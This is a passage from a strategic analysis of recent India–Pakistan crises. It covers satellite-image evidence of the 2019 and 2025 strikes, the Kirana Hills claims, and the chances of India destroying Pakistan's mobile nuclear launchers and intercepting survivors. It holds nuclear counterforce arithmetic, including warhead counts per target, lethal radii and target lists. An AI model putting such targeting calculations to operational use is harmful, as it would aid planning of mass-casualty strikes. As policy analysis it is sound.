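Scarr's *Satellite images show madrasa still standing at Balakot* found no visible holes in the roofs, no scorching, no blown-out walls and no displaced trees. Jeffrey Lewis and Dave Schmerler, two American analysts whom Reuters consulted, saw no bomb damage either. Military Periscope's *Imagery Shows Site Of Indian Strike Largely Intact* (2019) reported that the site had changed little since April 2018.

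*Satellite images show madrasa buildings still standing at scene of Indian bombing* (Arab News, 2019) noted that the Indian government had produced no evidence of a destroyed camp. According to *Satellite Images vs Bunker Buster Ammo* (The Quint), Indian media offered the explanation that the bombs had penetrating warheads that did "internal" damage. An Indian analyst who had studied similar images thought India had probably hit the site and that Pakistan had repaired it.

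The first explanation is not absurd, because a bomb half a metre wide might leave a hole of about one pixel in a 72 cm image, which an analyst could easily miss. But a large bomb that explodes inside a school building would normally damage the walls or lift the roof, and it is hard to see how Pakistan could have hidden such damage at several buildings within six days. The image therefore makes it very unlikely that India destroyed the camp, though it can't show how many people died.

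### The air bases in May 2025

The Indian Air Force had learned from that episode. After the strikes of 9–10 May 2025, it released satellite pictures of nine of the eleven sites it said it had hit. Christopher Clary compared the claims with commercial images in a Stimson Center paper dated 28 May. The table combines his findings with later ones.

| Site | What commercial images showed |
|---|---|
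| Sargodha, Rahim Yar Khan | Craters in the runways; repairs visible at Sargodha by 11 May |
| Sukkur, Bholari, Jacobabad | Damaged hangars; no clear evidence of destroyed aircraft |
| Nur Khan | Damage near the point of impact; later, a cleared site |
| Murid | A damaged building, and a crater at a suspected underground site |
| Chunian, Pasrur | Nothing by late May; Ladwig later cited images suggesting damaged radars |
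| Arifwala | Nothing by late May |
| Rafiqui | Nothing by late May, though Pakistan confirmed an attack |

The missile crater at Murid air base was 3 m wide, according to The Hitavada's *Extensive Damages IAF strikes created 3-meter wide crater at Murid air base*. It would be ten pixels across in an image with 30 cm resolution, but only one pixel across in Planet's daily pictures. The Week reported that Damien Symon, a researcher at the Intel Lab, took the site's double fence, watchtowers and earth-protected entrances as signs that it was valuable, perhaps a store for special equipment or a shelter for personnel. The picture could not show whether the missile had damaged anything below ground.

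Early interpretations of the images also changed. On 25 May, IANS's *Op-Sindoor* reported that the whole complex near the point of impact at Nur Khan was gone, and interpreted this as a sign of wider damage than previously thought. Pakistan may instead have demolished buildings that were no longer safe.

People who agreed that the strikes had left craters disagreed about how serious the damage was. Lewis concluded that the bases had "suffered some damage, but not of the sort that would disable them". The New York Times found the damage "far more contained than claimed", according to Daily Excelsior's *India appears to have had ‘clear edge’ in targeting Pak’s military facilities*. The Centre for Air Power Studies (2025), which also used Maxar pictures, wrote that the strikes had brought Pakistan "to its knees". Pakistan was repairing runways a day later, which fits the first two judgements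 better.

Procurement documents can help when satellite images are insufficient. Kristensen and colleagues cite Pakistani tenders for repairs at several bases, including Nur Khan, Sargodha and Masroor. Masroor, near Karachi, is not among India's eleven sites.

Satellite images gave much less support to Pakistan's claims. Pakistan said it had caused "major damages" at 15 Indian air bases, but Clary found no picture of meaningful damage at any of them. India admitted limited damage at four places, and the images of one, Udhampur, were ambiguous. The lack of visible damage is stronger evidence against missile hits than against drone hits. Pakistan's Fatah missiles carry warheads comparable to those of BrahMos, so their hits should have been visible from orbit. Its largest known attack drone carries a tenth as much explosive or less, and could have hit something without leaving damage visible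 in satellite images.

### The Kirana Hills

The Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, have long been associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme and contain tunnels that may hold weapons. After India struck the Sargodha runway on 10 May, claims spread on social media that it had also hit the hills and that radiation was leaking. Local videos suggested at least one explosion there, according to Kristensen and colleagues. But at least one of the clips being shared was a 2015 video of another conflict.

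On 12 May, Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, denied the strike. The Wire reported that he told journalists, "Thank you for telling us that Kirana Hills houses some nuclear installations," and then said, "We have not hit Kirana Hills". On 15 May the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said that, based on the information it had, there had been "no radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan", according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025).

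The IAEA's statement refutes the radiation story, but a strike could still have happened, because a missile can hit a hillside or a tunnel door without releasing anything radioactive.

On 18 July Symon posted a Google Earth image from June and marked on it "the impact location of India's strike on Kirana Hills". Symon said it might have been a warning strike, but Business Today's headline, *India struck Pakistan's nuclear warheads depot Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor* (2025), changed this to an attack on the depot itself. Northeast Herald's *How hard India hit! Pakistan still repairing airbases* went further and called the nuclear-linked target "confirmed".

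Specialists also disagree. In May 2025 Clary called the evidence for a strike "minimal". Kristensen and colleagues suggested in September that the explosion might have been unintentional, since both governments played it down. The weapons depot is about 8 km south of the air base, so a missile aimed at the runway would have had to go badly off course to hit it. In February 2026 Ladwig, citing a study by Fontanellaz, wrote that images had confirmed strikes on the entrances to underground complexes near Murid and Sargodha, but he found no evidence that India had aimed at nuclear weapons.

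Something probably hit the hills, but analysts can't tell from a mark on the ground what it was or whether India meant it to land there.

### The orders for pictures of Pahalgam

On 9 May 2025 ThePrint reported that customers had placed at least 12 orders with Maxar for images of Pahalgam and its surroundings between 2 and 22 February, twice the usual number. Gunmen killed 26 people there on 22 April. Maxar's partners included a Pakistani company, Business Systems International, whose founder had gone to prison in the United States for illegally exporting computer equipment to Pakistan's atomic energy commission.

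The data did not show who had placed the orders, and India's defence ministry is itself a Maxar customer. The listed dates include 12, 15, 18 and 21 February. This three-day spacing would fit a routine monitoring order at least as well as preparation for an attack. The gunmen were also on foot in a well-known tourist meadow, so they had little need for satellite images.

Maxar replied that BSI had not ordered any new images of the area that year, or any existing ones from its archive. Within hours it removed BSI from its list of partners, according to ThePrint's *Controversial Pakistani firm BSI removed as partner from US satellite company’s website*. Maxar did not explain why it had made BSI a partner. By then, Organiser's *Satellite surveillance and terror* (2025) was going beyond the evidence by describing "a calculated, state-backed operation".

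### Blackouts and fakes

Governments can cut off the supply of commercial satellite images through shutter control, which means stopping the satellite companies they license from taking or selling pictures of an area. Informal pressure can have the same effect. During the war with Iran in 2026, Planet Labs first held back its pictures of the Middle East for two weeks, then withheld them all indefinitely at the US government's request, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Vantor, as Maxar's imaging business is now called, set its own limits and denied that the government had asked for them.

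Maxar's pictures of the Pakistani bases, taken on 10 and 11 May 2025, reached the press within days, so any restriction on satellite images at the time can't have been total. In another crisis Washington might prefer a blackout, to keep either side from using the images for targeting. A blackout would also leave newspapers with less evidence to check a rumour about a nuclear site.

Faking damage in a satellite image takes little work. A 3 m crater in a 30 cm image covers only about 80 pixels, and an image generator can add the scorch marks and shadows. Putting a new date on an old picture is even easier. Analysts can expose a fake by finding the original in the supplier's archive or buying another company's picture from the same day, but that may take a day or more. Akhtar warns that doctored images, deepfakes and false claims about nuclear sites can leave leaders less time to decide and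 put them under public pressure to escalate.

### Why the pictures came too late to calm anyone

Public satellite images have often disproved false claims, but rarely in time. The Balakot picture appeared more than a week after the raid. In 2025 the main newspaper analyses appeared on 13 and 14 May, after the ceasefire on 10 May. During the fighting, people in both countries had to rely mostly on videos and official statements.

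Satellite images may also change which targets governments choose. In 2019 India could claim a success and Pakistan could say that little had happened, which made it easier for both to stop. If India expects newspapers to publish images of its strikes, it has a reason to prefer targets whose damage is visible from orbit, such as hangars and runways. Pakistan would then have more reason to hit back because it couldn't hide the damage.

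Commercial images matter more to India for targeting than its own satellite programme might suggest. India still depends on foreign suppliers for high-resolution pictures, though an Indian space scientist told ThePrint that these suppliers "have no obligation to be loyal to you". It can take its time measuring garages, tunnel entrances and runways in those pictures, but launchers on the road may have moved by the time a picture arrives.

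## Could India find and destroy Pakistan's mobile missiles?

India could probably destroy many of Pakistan's nuclear missile launchers if it struck while they were still in their garages. India would struggle to hit most of the launchers once crews had driven them out and hidden them. In either case, a disarming strike would have to destroy nearly all of them, which is much harder than destroying most.

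### Six steps to a confirmed kill

To destroy one launcher, India has to do six things:

1. Find a vehicle that might be a launcher.
2. Identify it as a launcher and not a fuel tanker or a decoy.
3. Follow it until the missile arrives.
4. Decide to attack while the position is still good.
5. Strike close enough to wreck it.
6. Confirm that it is wrecked, or attack again.

The chance of succeeding at all of the first five steps is the product of the chances of succeeding at each one. If each step works nine times in ten, all five work 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). For a 99 per cent chance of destroying a launcher, India would need each step to work 99.8 per cent of the time.

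The table applies this to the 76 Pakistani launchers with longer-range missiles. The inputs are guesses, and those for launchers in garages favor India.

| Step | Launcher in its garage | Launcher on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Find | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Identify | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Follow | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Decide in time | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Strike | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| All five | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Survivors out of 76 | 9 | 50 |

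In the sixth step India can attack again, but a crew whose garage had just been missed would drive away, so the second attack would be less likely to succeed than the first. It would raise the total from 0.89 to about 0.92, leaving six launchers. That also assumes that none of the nine launchers that survived the first attack fired before the second.

The fourth step is awkward for India because only its Political Council can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Shukla writes that armies can now hit a target within minutes of detecting it, instead of hours, and that this speed favours commanders who already have permission to fire. The council would not have time to consider each truck separately, so it would have to approve the whole hunt in advance.

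### What India would have to search

In peacetime, most of the 76 launchers are presumably at the six or so known garrisons, but there may be other garrisons. Pakistan has at least 260,000 km of roads, including about 14,000 km of national highways and motorways.

How hard a launcher is to find depends partly on where it is. On the crowded plains of Punjab, it can hide among other heavy trucks or inside a warehouse. Balochistan, which covers more than two-fifths of Pakistan, has far less traffic, so a launcher would stand out more, but much of the province is mountainous and far from India's radars. The deserts near the Indian border offer little cover, and heavy vehicles leave tracks in soft ground.

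India may know where a tunnel is without knowing what it contains. Clary and Narang think some of Pakistan's underground sites could hold dozens of launchers, or none. They call such a site a potential "warhead sponge", because India might have to hit every entrance to a tunnel that turns out to be empty. Israel faced a similar problem with Iran's deeply buried nuclear sites in June 2025 and depended on American B-2 bombers carrying very heavy bombs. India has no equivalent, and Shukla concludes that India can't rely on others to deal with Pakistan's hardened command posts.

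India might also use sensors on the ground. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), the American political scientist Daryl Press describes unattended devices that use vibration, sound or radiation to identify passing vehicles, and sometimes their cargo. Clary and Narang suggest that Indian spies or aircraft could plant sensors at important places in Pakistan. A sensor beside a garrison gate would detect passing trucks at night and through cloud, but it could not follow them.

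### How far a launcher can go in 20 minutes

Suppose an Indian satellite photographs a launcher moving at 40 km/h. India might take five minutes to receive and process the image, three to check it, three to decide whether to strike and three to launch a missile. If the missile then flies for six minutes, it arrives 20 minutes after the satellite took the photograph.

- Distance the launcher could have covered: 40 × 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 13.3 km.
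- Area it could be in: π × 13.3² ≈ 560 square kilometres.

The radius of destruction of a nuclear weapon grows with the cube root of its yield, as Press notes. By standard estimates, a one-megaton airburst produces a blast pressure of 5 pounds per square inch out to about 7 km. That is enough to bring down most houses, and the sums below assume that it would also wreck a launcher. For a 15-kiloton warhead, about the yield of the Hiroshima bomb:

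- Lethal radius: 7 × (15 ÷ 1,000)^(1/3) ≈ 1.7 km.
- Lethal area: π × 1.7² ≈ 9.1 square kilometres.
- Warheads needed: 560 ÷ 9.1 ≈ 62.

The lethal circles would have to overlap to leave no gaps, so India would need about 75 warheads, or two-fifths of its arsenal, to destroy one truck-mounted launcher. If launchers were tougher and the lethal radius were only 1.2 km, the number needed before allowing for overlap would double from 62 to 124.

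Roads make India's task much easier, because a truck that weighs tens of tonnes can't drive just anywhere. If India last saw the truck on a road without junctions and doesn't know which way it went, the truck must be somewhere on a stretch of 26.7 km. Each warhead covers 3.4 km of road, so eight would be enough. If India knew which way the truck was heading, it would need four. If the truck was last seen at a crossroads and could have taken any of four exits, India would need about 16.

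| Age of the sighting | Possible area (sq km) | Warheads, launcher anywhere | Warheads, launcher on one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 140 | 16 | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 560 | 62 | 8 |
| 60 minutes | 5,030 | 554 | 24 |

These numbers ignore overlap. A fresh sighting helps more than a larger warhead because halving the delay between sighting and strike cuts the area India must cover to a quarter. Without any sighting, India would need more than 4,000 warheads to cover Pakistan's national highways and motorways.

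Pakistan's Punjab has about 620 people per square kilometre, so a circle of 560 square kilometres would contain roughly 350,000 people. A nuclear barrage against one launcher there could kill as many people as an attack on a city.

Conventional missiles would avoid that, but India would need to know the truck's location far more precisely. If a warhead wrecks any truck within 30 m, it covers 60 m of road, so covering 26.7 km would take about 440 missiles. India would need to know where the truck was at the moment of impact, or use a weapon that could find it on arrival. A Harop drone suits this better than a BrahMos missile, as long as Pakistan doesn't shoot the drone down or jam it.

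### The odds of destroying every launcher

Suppose India attacks 50 launchers and has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one.

- Average number of survivors: 50 × 0.1 = 5.
- Chance that none survives: 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 per cent.

If India raised its chance against each launcher to 99 per cent, it would destroy all 50 about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Its chance of destroying all 76 longer-range launchers would be 47 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, India could miss only about one launcher in 1,500.

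Firing two missiles at each launcher greatly improves the odds only if the missiles fail independently. If each has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, both will then miss only 1 per cent of the time. This works well against missile silos, which don't move. Press calculates that two warheads from American Minuteman III missiles would have had a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about 96 per cent now, because the missiles have become more accurate. But launchers on trucks can move, and if India has the wrong position for one, both missiles will miss.

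The calculations for 50 and 76 launchers also assume that each launcher's chance of surviving does not depend on whether the others survive. In practice, many would survive or be destroyed together. One leaked order could send every crew out of its garrison, and one type of camouflage net could hide every truck from India's software. But a single nuclear warhead could destroy a dozen launchers in a garrison such as Akro.

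Suppose that nine times out of ten India's intelligence is excellent and it destroys each launcher with a probability of 99 per cent. The tenth time, something goes badly wrong and the probability is only 9 per cent. The average probability is still 90 per cent, so on average five launchers out of 50 still survive. But the chance of destroying all 50 rises from 0.5 to 54 per cent. In the bad case, about 45 survive.

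Correlation therefore makes both complete success and disaster more likely, and India could not easily tell in advance which to expect. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) point out in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that a country may not practise all its countermeasures in peacetime, so an attacker can't be sure its software will cope with them. An army can learn from its mistakes during a long conventional war, but it probably won't have time to in the run-up to a nuclear one.

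### Aircraft and the full list of targets

Pakistan could also deliver nuclear bombs by aircraft. According to Clary and Narang, its nuclear-capable aircraft normally operate from just four airfields but would almost certainly spread out in a crisis. They count the warheads India might need as follows:

- 11 main flying bases, two warheads each: 22.
- 24 more airfields with paved runways longer than 7,500 feet (2,300 m), one each: 24.
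- 43 more airfields with shorter runways that the Mirage 5 might be able to use, one each: 43.

That comes to 89, which they describe as nearly 100. It doesn't include motorways, although Pakistan's air force practises landing on them.

Even a direct hit on an air base might not destroy every aircraft there. An American study from the 1950s found that parking bombers at the edges of a base instead of in the middle cut losses to a 40-kiloton bomb from 80 to 22 per cent. India could use a larger bomb, if it has one that works. Clary and Narang estimate that a 10-kiloton bomb on the base at Sargodha would kill fewer than 35,000 people, while one big enough to destroy aircraft along the perimeter would kill nearly 400,000. A smaller bomb that exploded near the ground could crater the runway, but would also produce radioactive fallout. At bases closer to the border, some fallout would probably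 land in India.

The next table adds missiles and tunnels. It assigns two warheads to each garrison, each launcher and each of the 22 underground sites that the Centre for Air Power Studies has counted. The number for underground sites assumes that each has two entrances.

| Targets | Warheads before dispersal | Warheads after dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 missile garrisons | 12 | 0 |
| 76 longer-range launchers | 0 | 152 |
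| 22 underground sites | 44 | 44 |
| Airfields | 22 | 89 |
| Total | 78 | 285 |

India could cover the first list with the 104 warheads on its land-based ballistic missiles, but even its whole arsenal of about 190 could not cover the second. The totals for both lists leave out command posts, naval bases, the 50 short-range launchers and any warhead stores outside the listed sites.

India could assign some of these targets, especially garages and runways, to conventional missiles. But Pakistan can repair runways quickly, as it did in May 2025, so a few craters would ground its aircraft only briefly.

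### The Scud hunt of 1991

The best-known search for mobile missiles took place in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles from trucks. American and allied aircraft carried out nearly 1,500 strikes against the launchers. Aircrews believed they had destroyed about 80, but according to Clary and Narang, they probably destroyed none. They most likely hit decoys and vehicles such as fuel tankers, which looked much like launchers on their sensors.

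The United States had the equipment to hunt Iraq's mobile missiles, including spy satellites and U-2 aircraft with cameras and imaging radar, and Clary and Narang don't think India's sensors in 2018 were enormously better. But the Americans were unprepared, because they had not identified Iraq's launch sites and hiding places before the war. India has probably been looking for Pakistan's for decades.

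The false reports are the most worrying part of the story for a country planning a disarming strike. If Indian pilots or software reported 80 kills in the same way, India's leaders might believe they had disarmed Pakistan when they had not. Software can be just as overconfident. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force missile-recognition program that, in a changed test, was right 25 per cent of the time but estimated its success rate at 90 per cent.

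### The hunt for Iran's launchers in 2025

Israel did much better against Iran in June 2025. It claims to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's pre-war force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles, according to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and later waves contained only tens. Some of that decline could have come from crews hiding or Iran saving missiles, so it doesn't prove Israel's count.

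CSIS considers Israel's campaign against Iran a better guide to an attack on nuclear forces than the Scud hunt, because Israel had more at stake and had prepared for years, infiltrating Iran's military and smuggling attack drones into the country. Ukraine used a similar method against Russia the same month, after 18 months of planning. Drones hidden in cargo trucks hit about 40 aircraft and, by some estimates, damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's usable strategic bombers. India could try something similar near Pakistan's garrisons, where the launchers would be most exposed while still parked.

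But even if Israel's claim is right, about 240 Iranian launchers survived. A similar result against Pakistan would leave 51 of the 76 longer-range launchers. Israel could accept that many survivors because Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads, and every launcher it destroyed reduced the damage to its cities. Israel also hunted the launchers for twelve days while Iran kept firing. India's strike would fail if even one Pakistani nuclear missile got through in that time.

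Israel could also keep aircraft over Iran and wait for launchers to appear, which India could not do over Pakistan in May 2025. The Iranian case therefore suggests that Pakistan could lose many launchers in a long air campaign, but it is weak evidence that India could destroy them all at once.

### Have better sensors changed the odds?

Press and Keir Lieber have argued since 2017 that technology is making nuclear weapons much easier to find and destroy. Press points to a wider range of sensors, drones that can watch for long periods, and AI that can pick out launchers from background clutter. He accepts that early AI was easy to fool, but expects it to improve as engineers train it on more data. He also argues that accurate missiles have made hardened sites more vulnerable. For garages and tunnel doors, that is hard to dispute.

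The disagreement is mainly about tracking trucks on the move. Lieber and Press relied on satellites passing over roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other sensors helping between passes. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) doubts that this would track crews in real time if they hide and use deception. A truck travelling at 40 km/h could reach any point in an area of about 800 square kilometres between passes, so the drones would have to do most of the tracking.

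Technical studies also cast doubt on tracking launchers from space. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis, simulates the use of radar satellites to track mobile launchers and plan attacks on them. It finds that this would require at least 50 satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total, and that cheap countermeasures could still defeat them. India's 52 planned SBS-III satellites will cost only about a hundredth as much and will not all carry radar, so their number is weak evidence that India could track launchers.

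An American plan that the Congressional Budget Office studied in 2007 shows why the cost is so high. Its 21 large radar satellites would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build. Fetter and Sankaran report that, even on the most optimistic assumptions, the system could have watched fairly fast vehicles in a given area for at most 67 per cent of the time. Taking radar pictures with 1 m detail for 75 per cent of the time would have required 88 satellites.

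The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each extra satellite in the 2007 study. However, Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each small satellite covers about a hundredth as much ground per orbit. A hundred of them would cost $0.5–1 billion, so the price of covering the same area has fallen by half at most. A large fleet would pass over each place more often, though, and Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the ground persistently. A Canadian satellite has already detected cars moving at only 8 km/h.

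Cameras are a much weaker threat. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that places on land have both daylight and clear skies only about 30 per cent of the time. They checked the weather at four American nuclear bases and found that all four were visible at once for less than 1 per cent of the year. Pakistan is drier than much of the United States, but night would still hide its garrisons from ordinary cameras about half the time.

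The size of the attacker's arsenal matters too. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that American radar satellites could track China's launchers persistently, but did not think the launchers were certain to survive, because the United States had enough warheads to attack large areas where launchers might be. India has too few warheads to make up for poor tracking in this way.

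*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from FPRI, an American research institute, argues that new technology makes such missiles easier to attack, but that hiders and hunters adapt to each other. For India in 2026, the critics have the stronger case on launchers that have left their garrisons, because India's radar satellites leave hours-long gaps in coverage and its drones might not survive over Pakistan. Press's argument applies much better to launchers still at known bases, and it may apply more widely if large constellations of radar satellites become affordable.

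### Before and after the launchers leave

A surprise attack would come before Pakistan had noticed a threat and moved its launchers. Surprise makes a large difference in CSIS's calculations for China, which assume an American nuclear attack and use a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020. In peacetime, very few Chinese mobile missiles survive. If China's forces are on high alert, up to 22 launchers survive an attack in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads in total. The United States has far more warheads and better sensors than India, so the high-alert result is discouraging for Indian planners.

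A disarming strike would have the best chance of success in quiet times, when India would have the least reason to attack. An Indian government would probably consider one only in a grave crisis. By then Pakistan would be watching for a strike, and some launchers might already have left their bases.

Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker who can see preparations for dispersal may think it has a short window in which to strike. For India, that window would open when it learned from satellites or spies that crews were getting ready, and it would narrow as launchers left their base. Using the odds in the first table, about 9 of the 76 launchers would survive if all were in their garages, 19 if a quarter had already left, and about 30 if half had left.

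## Missile defence against the weapons that survive

If India attacked Pakistan's launchers and missed a few, it would have to shoot down whatever missiles the surviving launchers fired. India's missile defences are too weak to stop Pakistan's whole arsenal, but they might stop a handful of missiles. A weak defence is therefore much more useful after a disarming strike than before one.

### Five missiles instead of 50

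In the earlier example, India attacked 50 launchers with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, and five survived on average. Suppose each of those five fires one missile with one warhead, and India has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each missile.

- Chance of stopping all five: 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent.
- Average number that get through: 5 × 0.2 = 1.

If all 50 launchers had fired, ten missiles would have got through on average, and India's chance of stopping all 50 would have been about one in 70,000.

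More or fewer than five launchers might survive. Each launcher has a 10 per cent chance of surviving the strike, and its missile then has a 20 per cent chance of getting past the defences, so the chance of both is 2 per cent. The chance that none of the 50 missiles hits India is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. Without missile defence it would be 0.5 per cent. India would still be more likely than not to lose at least one city, but the size of this increase explains why Pakistan worries about even a mediocre defence.

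The 80 per cent figure is an assumption, and it applies only to places that India defends. India has more than 50 urban areas with over a million people. If Pakistan aimed two of its five missiles at undefended urban areas, India could not intercept those two.

### What India has built and tested

India began its ballistic missile defence programme in 1999. It has two tiers. One interceptor is meant to hit missiles above most of the atmosphere, and another to hit any that get past the first, at altitudes of up to about 30 km.

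Long-range radars guide India's missile defences. A radar near Delhi can't detect a missile launched 600 km away until it rises above the horizon, at a height of about 28 km (600² ÷ (2 × 6,371), where 6,371 km is the Earth's radius). By then the missile's motor has nearly finished burning. India has no publicly known satellites that could detect the heat of a launch earlier.

| Layer | Meant to stop | Tests or combat use | State in late 2026 |
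|---|---|---|---|
| First phase (PDV and AAD interceptors) | Ballistic missiles with ranges up to about 2,000 km | Modified Prithvi missiles as targets | Extent of deployment undisclosed |
| Second phase (AD-1 and AD-2) | Ballistic missiles with ranges up to 5,000 km | June 2026; range of targets undisclosed | Not in service |
| S-400 | Aircraft, cruise missiles, some ballistic missiles | Combat in May 2025 | Four of five systems delivered |
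| Barak-8 | Aircraft, cruise missiles, some ballistic missiles | Combat in May 2025 | In service |
| Project Kusha | Aircraft and missiles, at 150–400 km | Test in July 2026 | In development |

On 10 and 11 June 2026 DRDO carried out what the defence ministry called three consecutive tests. According to Naval News' *India Conducts Spate of Tests for Anti-Ship, Land Attack, BMD*, one was of an anti-ship missile and the other two were of interceptors. AD-1 works inside the atmosphere and AD-2 above it. The ministry said both interceptors hit their targets and that India could now engage missiles "up to Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles". Mandal, in *India conducts maiden flight test of NASM-MR anti-ship missile*, puts the limit lower, at 5,000 km, and notes that the ministry released no test parameters or results.

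For Pakistan the difference hardly matters, since its longest-range missile flies 2,750 km. When the interceptors are deployed matters more. Pasricha (2026), in *India touts new ballistic missile defense prowess after tests*, quotes the Delhi analyst Ajay Lele as saying "it remains to be seen when they can be operationalized". Government sources told News Arena India that the interceptors still had to go through user trials, in which the armed forces test a weapon themselves.

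The Russian S-400 is the most capable long-range system India has in service. ORF's *Air Defence Mechanisms* (2025) gives its maximum range as 400 km and its maximum altitude as 30 km. The 400 km range applies to large aircraft. Its range against ballistic missiles is usually given as about 60 km, so a battery can protect a nearby city or base but not a whole state.

India ordered five S-400 systems from Russia in 2018. The fourth arrived in May–June 2026 and the fifth could follow early in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *India could get its fifth S-400 system from Russia early next year* (2026). According to a press report on DRDO's website, the first two are along the border with Pakistan, the third is in the east, and the fifth will probably go to the Chinese border. The same report says India has approved five more systems and decided to buy 280 missiles, partly to replace those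 it fired in 2025.

India plans to join these defences into one national network by 2035 under Mission Sudarshan Chakra, which Modi announced in August 2025. The network is meant to combine the S-400, Project Kusha, the shorter-range Akash missiles and the ballistic missile defence programme, according to Jagran's *S-400, कुशा और आकाश* (2026). Kusha is India's own long-range air-defence project. In late July, Hindustan Times' *India to test-fire 3 Kusha interceptors as Mission Sudarshan Chakra acquires speed* (2026) reported that its three interceptors were about to fly. Organiser's *Project Kusha* (2026) reported a successful test three days later, but the national network is still mostly a plan.

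### The missile over Sirsa

In May 2025, Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India for the first time. India's defences appear to have worked against these limited attacks on the night of 9–10 May, according to the Stimson Center. A Swiss study found that Pakistan's drones and missiles failed to penetrate India's layered defences, The Wire reported. The study also found no verified evidence that Pakistan had destroyed an S-400 battery, according to The Sunday Guardian. Arif (2026), writing from the Pakistani side, argues that the conflict debunked many of the myths about the S-400.

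The best-known interception was of a Fatah-II, which has a range of 400 to 450 km. The Tribune's *Delhi-bound Fatah-II missile shot down over Sirsa* reported that India brought it down on its way to the capital region, and listed the S-400 and the Akash-NG among the systems that could have done it. Indian reports cited by EurAsian Times credit the Barak-8 instead.

An interception over Sirsa, about 235 km short of Delhi, casts doubt on the claim that the Fatah-II was aimed at the capital. On an ordinary 45-degree arc of 450 km, a missile at that point would still be 235 × (1 − 235 ÷ 450) ≈ 112 km up, far above the S-400's 30 km ceiling and the Barak-8's lower one. Either the Fatah-II was flying a much flatter path or it was aimed at something nearer, such as the air base at Sirsa.

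The Fatah-II was easier to stop than most of the missiles that would matter after a disarming strike. It re-enters at about 2 km a second at full range, while a Shaheen-II fired to 2,000 km re-enters at about 4.1 km a second. None of the systems credited with shooting it down belongs to the two-tier programme, so the fighting did not test that programme's interceptors. India's most striking claims for the S-400 concern aircraft, which fly far slower than these missiles.

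There is also no reliable count of how many ballistic missiles Pakistan fired and how many India hit, so outsiders cannot work out a success rate. A short run of successes would prove little. Even if India had stopped ten out of ten, its true success rate could be as low as 74 per cent, because a defence with that rate would stop all ten about one time in 20.

### DRDO's 99.8 per cent

DRDO once claimed that its two-tier missile defence would stop an incoming missile 99.8 per cent of the time. If that were true, India would have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all five surviving missiles, which would change the whole assessment of a disarming strike.

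If each tier fires one shot and failures are independent, both shots can miss no more than 0.2 per cent of the time. If the shots are equally reliable, each must hit about 95.5 per cent of the time (a miss rate of √0.002 ≈ 4.5 per cent). DRDO would need about 65 hits in a row to show that hit rate with 95 per cent confidence. It has announced roughly 20 interceptor tests since 2006, and some failed. The crews in those tests also knew that a target was coming and roughly where it would go.

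Assuming that the two tiers fail independently is an even bigger problem, because both depend on radars and computers that Pakistan could jam, deceive or bomb. If something they share fails one time in 20, the system can't stop more than 95 per cent of missiles on average, however good the interceptors are. Such a failure would also let all five missiles through together.

Shukla's assessment is much more sober. In a table of India's air defences, Shukla rates the S-400's chances against ballistic missiles as high, but treats it as a normal planning assumption that some will get through when an enemy fires many at once. Shukla also estimates there that India would use up 60 to 80 per cent of its S-400 missiles in 72 hours of intense fighting. If India launched a disarming strike on the fourth day of a conventional war, it might therefore have 20 to 40 per cent of its S-400 missiles left to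 intercept Pakistan's surviving missiles.

An Indian prime minister who believed the 99.8 per cent figure would estimate a 99 per cent chance that India would escape unharmed after the strike on 50 launchers. If the defence actually worked 80 per cent of the time, the chance would be 36 per cent.

### Decoys, cruise missiles and lack of time

Decoys work best in space, where a foil balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it down. The upper tier may therefore have to fire at both. If each of the five surviving missiles releases one warhead and four good decoys, India faces 25 objects and needs 50 interceptors to fire twice at each. If it has only enough interceptors to engage half of the objects, its chance of stopping any given warhead falls from 80 to 40 per cent, and its chance of stopping all five from 33 to 1 per cent.

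Lower down, thicker air slows the balloons and exposes the real warheads, but there is very little time left. On the 600 km flight from Sargodha to Delhi described earlier, a missile on a 45-degree arc peaks at about 150 km. Ignoring air resistance, it then takes:

- From 80 km up to the ground: 55 seconds.
- From 30 km up to the ground: 18 seconds.

India could fire two lower-tier interceptors together in that time, but it could not fire one and wait to see whether it hit before firing another.

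Cities near the border would have even less protection. A missile with a range of 300 km on a flatter, 30-degree path peaks at 300 × tan 30° ÷ 4 ≈ 43 km, which is probably too low for the upper tier. India's tests leave it unclear how well the system would handle such short flights. In July 2024 DRDO launched an interceptor four minutes after its target had taken off, by which time a missile on the five-minute path to Delhi would be a minute from the city.

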